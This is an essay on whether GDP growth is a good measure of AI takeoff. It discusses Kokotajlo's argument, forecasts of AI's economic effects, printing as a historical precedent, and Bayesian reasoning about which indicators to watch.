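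The second and third premises are hard to dispute. The first is a choice about what matters, and someone who cares mainly about living standards could reasonably keep output as the target. The fourth supports only the claim that the events could come in either order. Kokotajlo's stronger conclusion, that the point of no return will probably come first, depends on the fifth, a list of stories without probabilities, and someone else could list stories in which growth comes first. Kokotajlo accepts that the arguments are not conclusive.

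The post also offers a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output still seemed to be on its ancient trend. Christiano objected to this precedent, and Kokotajlo took the objection seriously. One problem is that a world average doesn't show what was happening in the conquering countries. On the Maddison Project's figures, the population of what is now the United Kingdom grew by about 0.4 per cent a year between 1500 and 1700, compared with 0.14 per cent over the previous five centuries. The Black Death explains part of the difference, because it lowered the earlier average. English productivity also began to rise around 1600, so an observer of England alone would have had some warning by 1700. But Hernán Cortés had conquered Mexico by 1521, long before its inhabitants could have taken any warning from these figures.

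The Reformation may be a better precedent. Most German cities that adopted it had done so by the 1540s, about sixty years before English productivity began to rise.

### The best replies

In a comment on the post, Matthew Barnett cited research finding that major technologies can slow growth at first, as in the J-curve. If so, a forecaster waiting for an acceleration might see a slowdown first and draw the wrong conclusion, which supports Kokotajlo's argument.

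The version of *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website answers three objections, including that every measure is imperfect and GDP is at least easy to measure. Kokotajlo replies that an imprecise definition of the right thing is better than a precise definition of the wrong thing. That is reasonable for deciding what to worry about but less helpful for forecasting, because people can't score a forecast unless they agree on what happened.

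Another objection is that AI can be economically useful in many ways but cause a point of no return in only a few, so growth should accelerate somewhat first. Kokotajlo answers that AI might need to automate around 30 per cent of human tasks to accelerate growth, and that by then it could plausibly do enough to cause at least one point of no return. His answer depends on whether useful abilities come before exceptional ones. Recent experience partly supports him, since AI has settled many well-known open problems in mathematics while American productivity has grown at its usual pace.

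The third objection is that investors would notice major uses of AI early, so the value of AI companies could replace GDP as the measure. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be significantly better than GDP. Share prices move early, but they also rise for technologies that disappoint, so they would give false alarms.

Christiano replied, according to Kokotajlo's later review of the post, that AI companies will be able to release products much faster than earlier industries did. Firms could then use each model widely, and growth could accelerate, before a much better model appeared months or years later. So far, adoption has been quick but growth has not accelerated.

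Another commenter, Ofer, suggested adding foreseeability to the definition of a slow takeoff. Takeoff would not be slow if someone built a transformative capability when most influential people thought it very unlikely to appear within a year. This is easy to measure, because researchers can ask experts for forecasts now and count how often events surprise them.

*Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”*, a short post from the same online community, uses typists as its example. GDP did not show computers replacing them, so the post asks which metrics would have shown it. A count of people by occupation would have, and governments already collect one.

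### Where the two sides stand in 2026

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, now forecasts capabilities. The main milestone in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) is the full automation of coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point when AI is so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

The group's preferred method starts from coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes engineers. If uplift minus one doubles at a steady pace, then

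time to milestone = doubling time × log₂((uplift at milestone − 1) / (uplift today − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimates the uplift at 2 today and 20 at the milestone, with a doubling time of five months. The table shows how much the answer depends on today's uplift.

| Uplift today | Doubling time | Time until uplift reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 (roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound) | 5 months | 44 months |
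| 2 (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 5 months | 21 months |
| 4 (average in a survey of Anthropic staff) | 3.5 months | 9 months |

The forecast's target is specific enough that the forecast can be proved wrong, which is a strength. But its inputs are mostly engineers' opinions of their own speed, and its estimates range from nine months to almost four years.

Another of the group's methods extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, so Kokotajlo has accepted an economic measure, though for a single industry and not the whole economy. A third method uses the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Kokotajlo notes that all three methods gave much the same answer. But the same few people chose the inputs for each, and the group acknowledges that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

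Other researchers look for the effects in national statistics. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators, including output, productivity, interest rates, energy use and the share of income that goes to owners of capital. For each indicator, it fits a trend to the years up to 2019 and simulates how much the indicator would vary if it stayed near its 2010 level. A reading higher than 95 per cent of the simulations counts as strong evidence of explosive growth, and a reading higher than 80 to 95 per cent of them counts as mild evidence.

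Seven of the 12 indicators are neutral, including output growth and productivity growth. Three show mild evidence of takeoff and two show strong evidence, but the researchers see no decisive sign of it. By chance alone, 12 independent indicators would produce 0.6 strong readings on average. The two strong readings, for capital's share of income and for software and research as a share of business assets, continue rises that began long before recent AI. Because the rule compares today's value with 2010, it counts such rises as evidence and can give a false alarm.

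### What forecasters expect

Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, collected 14 forecasts published between March 2023 and September 2025. The table gives a selection.

| Forecast | Extra growth per year (percentage points) | Output after ten years at that pace, relative to no extra growth |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | 1.007 times |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 0.15 | 1.015 times |
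| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | 1.16 times |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | 2.8 | 1.3 times |
| Korinek and Suh, full automation within 20 years | 18 | 5 times |
| Epoch AI's GATE model | 30 | 14 times |

Only the last row reaches Cotra's threshold. Korinek and Suh's figure is just short of Christiano's four-year doubling. According to OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested growth of 10 to 15 per cent a year, which would meet neither threshold.

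The low forecasts are not independent, because researchers at the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund used Acemoglu's framework, and Aghion and Bunel reused it with different inputs. The high forecasts depend heavily on their assumptions. Ege Erdil, the lead author of the GATE model, said he did not personally predict growth of 30 per cent over the next ten years. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* recommends treating explosive growth as neither impossible nor certain.

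Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, complained that most academic forecasts assume AI will get no better, and called for more forecasts of its economic effects. Cunningham thought forecasters disagreed about growth mainly because they disagreed about how capable AI would become. If so, tests of capability would settle most of that disagreement.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) tested this by separating the two questions. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They asked for an overall forecast of the American economy, then for forecasts assuming slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

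The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 per cent chance on average and the moderate one 47 per cent. Their median forecast of GDP growth was 2.5 per cent a year, both for 2025–2029 and for 2045–2049. If progress was rapid, they expected 3.3 per cent in the first period and 3.5 per cent in the second, while the AI experts expected 5.3 per cent in the second. Disagreement about the long run was mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how capable AI would become. On this evidence, better tests of capability would leave much of the dispute unresolved.

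Economists expected modest growth even with very capable AI, citing the slow spread of electricity, cars and personal computers, an ageing population, and shortages of energy and chips. But the sample may be unrepresentative. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 147 completed the survey, which took about eight hours. They adjusted the economists' answers for experience and region, but this could not correct for other differences between people who accepted and those who declined.

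In July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) published a statement, signed by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, that AI "could drive an unprecedented transformation of our economy" (Newsday, 2026). The statement is consistent with the survey, because people can think an outcome possible and still leave it out of their median forecast.

### The order in which printing's effects appeared

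| Outcome | When it changed | Could someone at the time have tracked it? | When scholars built the main series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of books | From the 1460s | Yes, any regular buyer | 2004 (Clark), 2019 (Dittmar) |
| Professors' pay in Italy | 1475–1499 for medicine, after 1500 for mathematics | Yes, from a university's payroll | 2019 (Dittmar) |
| Religion of German cities | After 1517, with new laws from 1521 | Yes, city by city | 2010s (Rubin, Dittmar and Seabold) |
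| Growth of cities with a press | Between 1500 and 1600 | Only for one town at a time, from tax lists | 1980s (Bairoch and colleagues) |
| Output per head in England | Around 1600, judging by productivity | No | 2000s to 2020s (Clark, Broadberry's group, Bouscasse and colleagues) |

Someone living through these changes could have tracked the first three, but only by knowing in advance which records to keep. Nearly all the figures that now make the order clear come from scholars working more than four centuries later. AI Impacts wanted to use an even more direct measure, the number of pages a worker could produce per hour, but found no suitable data.

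The order also combines different places, and no single country shows the whole sequence. Professors' pay rose in Italy, religion changed in Germany, and output per head grew in England. Italy had early presses and better-paid professors but stayed Catholic, and its academic human capital was falling by 1600. England became Protestant and grew rich, but only three of its cities had presses before 1500. The sequence is therefore a weak guide to what would happen next in any one country, but it is better evidence that output per head can be among the last things to change.

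### How much a flat statistic should change a forecast

Bayes' rule shows how much an observation should change someone's mind. If *p* is the probability that a technology is transformative before the observation, then

new probability = *p* × *h* / (*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*),

where *h* is the chance of seeing the observation if the technology is transformative and *f* is the chance of seeing it if not. Suppose a forecaster starts with even odds, so *p* is 0.5. The values of *h* and *f* in the table are assumptions.

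| Observation | *h* | *f* | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth stays near normal | 0.80 | 0.95 | 46% |
| Output growth jumps | 0.20 | 0.05 | 80% |
| A better measure moves | 0.60 | 0.10 | 86% |
| The better measure does not move | 0.40 | 0.90 | 31% |

One would expect near-normal growth in the early years whether or not the technology is transformative, so seeing it should barely change the forecast. A jump in output would be much more informative, but on these assumptions a forecaster has only a one-in-five chance of seeing one even if the technology is transformative. The better measure is informative whether or not it moves.

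The economists' combined forecasts give a rough check on the table's first row. The middle 80 per cent of outcomes for 2025–2029 ran from 0.7 to 4.6 per cent growth overall, and from 1.2 to 6.4 per cent if AI progress was rapid. If both distributions are roughly bell-shaped, the probability of growth below 4 per cent is about 82 per cent overall and 54 per cent with rapid progress. Someone who gave rapid progress a 50 per cent chance would lower that to about 40 per cent after seeing growth below 4 per cent. This shift is larger than the one in the table but still modest.

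Applying the rule again for each new year of flat growth would be a mistake. Ten flat years would lower the probability from 50 to 15 per cent if each year were independent evidence. But if growth is flat this year because firms are slow to reorganise, or because the industry is small, it will probably be flat next year for the same reason. Repeating the calculation over the 150 years after Gutenberg would have made a late effect of printing seem practically impossible.

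### Why good measures are hard to find

To estimate *f* for a measure, a forecaster needs to know how often it moved for technologies that changed little. Suppose researchers checked ten such technologies and the measure moved for one. The best estimate of *f* is 0.1, but a standard 95 per cent interval runs from almost zero to 0.45. If *f* were 0.45, a movement in the measure would raise the probability of large change only from 50 to 57 per cent.

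Choosing measures after the fact makes this worse. Suppose a forecaster watches ten unrelated measures, each with *h* of 0.6 and *f* of 0.1. At least one would move 65 per cent of the time for an unimportant technology, and almost always for a transformative one. Seeing at least one move would therefore raise the probability that the technology is transformative from 50 to only 61 per cent. If a single measure chosen in advance moved, the probability would rise to 86 per cent.

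All the measures from printing have this problem, since people study printing because it mattered. A historian who looks for early signs only in a success will find some, but can't tell how often the same signs appear when little follows. AI Impacts looked for jumps in European book production and measured each by how many years of earlier growth it represented. It found jumps of 180 years' worth in 1500 and 138 in 1550, after printing, but also 161 in 900 and 134 in 1200, when scribes copied every book by hand. The data are thin and come at long intervals, but taken at face value, they would have led a forecaster to announce a revolution at least twice before Gutenberg.

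The telegraph, radio and television would be useful test cases. For each one, researchers could check whether the price of its product fell, whether specialists' pay rose, whether governments passed new laws, and when output responded. Adoption alone would probably be a poor indicator of importance. Television went from about a tenth of American homes in 1950 to almost nine in ten by 1960, and few historians would rank it with printing. All three technologies succeeded commercially, so the test cases should also include failures, such as the Picturephone, which AT&T launched in 1970 and few people bought.

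Somebody would still have to decide which of these technologies were transformative, and there is no common unit for measuring how transformative each one was. Historians could rank the technologies first, without seeing the series, so that researchers couldn't adjust the ranking to suit the measures.

### Where AI differs from printing

A printing press could copy an astronomer's tables but not improve them, whereas AI can do some of the research itself. That could shorten the delay between ideas becoming easier to obtain and output rising. Italian universities paid science professors more after printing arrived, perhaps because books made their knowledge more valuable, but if AI replaces part of what researchers do, their pay could fall while science speeds up. Most early-career mathematicians in one survey already thought their prospects had worsened. So a forecaster should expect pay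 to change, but shouldn't assume it will rise.

AI is also spreading much faster than printing did. Fifty years after Gutenberg, most European cities had never had a press. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a series of surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute, provides a baseline for AI. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that its experts expect generative AI to assist with 18 per cent of work hours in 2030, up from about 4 per cent in November 2024.

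Christiano once described slow takeoff as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Dividing printing's 150-year delay by those factors gives a delay of 18 months to 15 years. Counting from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, growth would have accelerated by mid-2024 at the fast end, or would accelerate by late 2037 at the slow end. It did not accelerate by mid-2024.

Control over supply also differs. Printing had its largest religious effects where several printers competed and no authority could control them all, whereas a few companies build the most capable AI models. These companies can withhold a model, change which positions it will argue for, or keep data private, as Anthropic did with much of the evidence on how far AI speeds up the company's own research. AI's effects may therefore depend more on a few decisions than printing's did, which would make them harder to forecast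 from past trends. Still, the leaders' advantage may be small. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* puts the best Chinese models only about four months behind the leaders on one index of capabilities, though the group behind it suspects that the true gap is larger.

### Questions that a source could settle

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* suggests checking which assumptions behind the growth forecasts hold in the real economy. The questions below apply the same approach to output, AI use, knowledge, beliefs and competition.

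| Question | Latest value | Source that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Will American labour productivity grow by at least 4 per cent a year on average from 2027 to 2029? | 2.1 per cent | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Will output growth or total factor productivity growth count as strong evidence of takeoff before 2029? | Neutral for both | Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker |
| Will generative AI assist with at least 18 per cent of work hours in 2030? | About 4 per cent in late 2024 | The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel |
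| Will a model solve at least 14 of the 68 problems in *FrontierMath Erdős* before 2028, for $300 each? | 2 | Adamczewski and Bloom's published results |
| Will AI bots beat professional forecasters by a statistically significant margin before 2028? | Professionals ahead by 0.26 points | Metaculus |
| Will human page views of Wikipedia fall by at least 8 per cent in 2027? | Down about 8 per cent in 2025 | Wikimedia Foundation |
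| Will at least four companies have a model within five points of the leader at the end of 2027? | Leaders gain about 15 points a year | Epoch Capabilities Index |

The first question uses a three-year average because productivity often jumps briefly after a recession. The last question is included because the number of competing printers predicted where Protestant printing would be heaviest. The five points in that question equal about four months of progress at the current pace.

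Anyone forecasting these questions should write down two probabilities for each, one assuming AI is transformative and one assuming it is not. If the two are nearly equal, the answer will reveal little about which assumption is right. The forecaster should also save a copy of each source's rules, because a later reading might not measure the same thing. The Stanford researchers already plan to add an indicator, and Metaculus could change how it chooses its bots.
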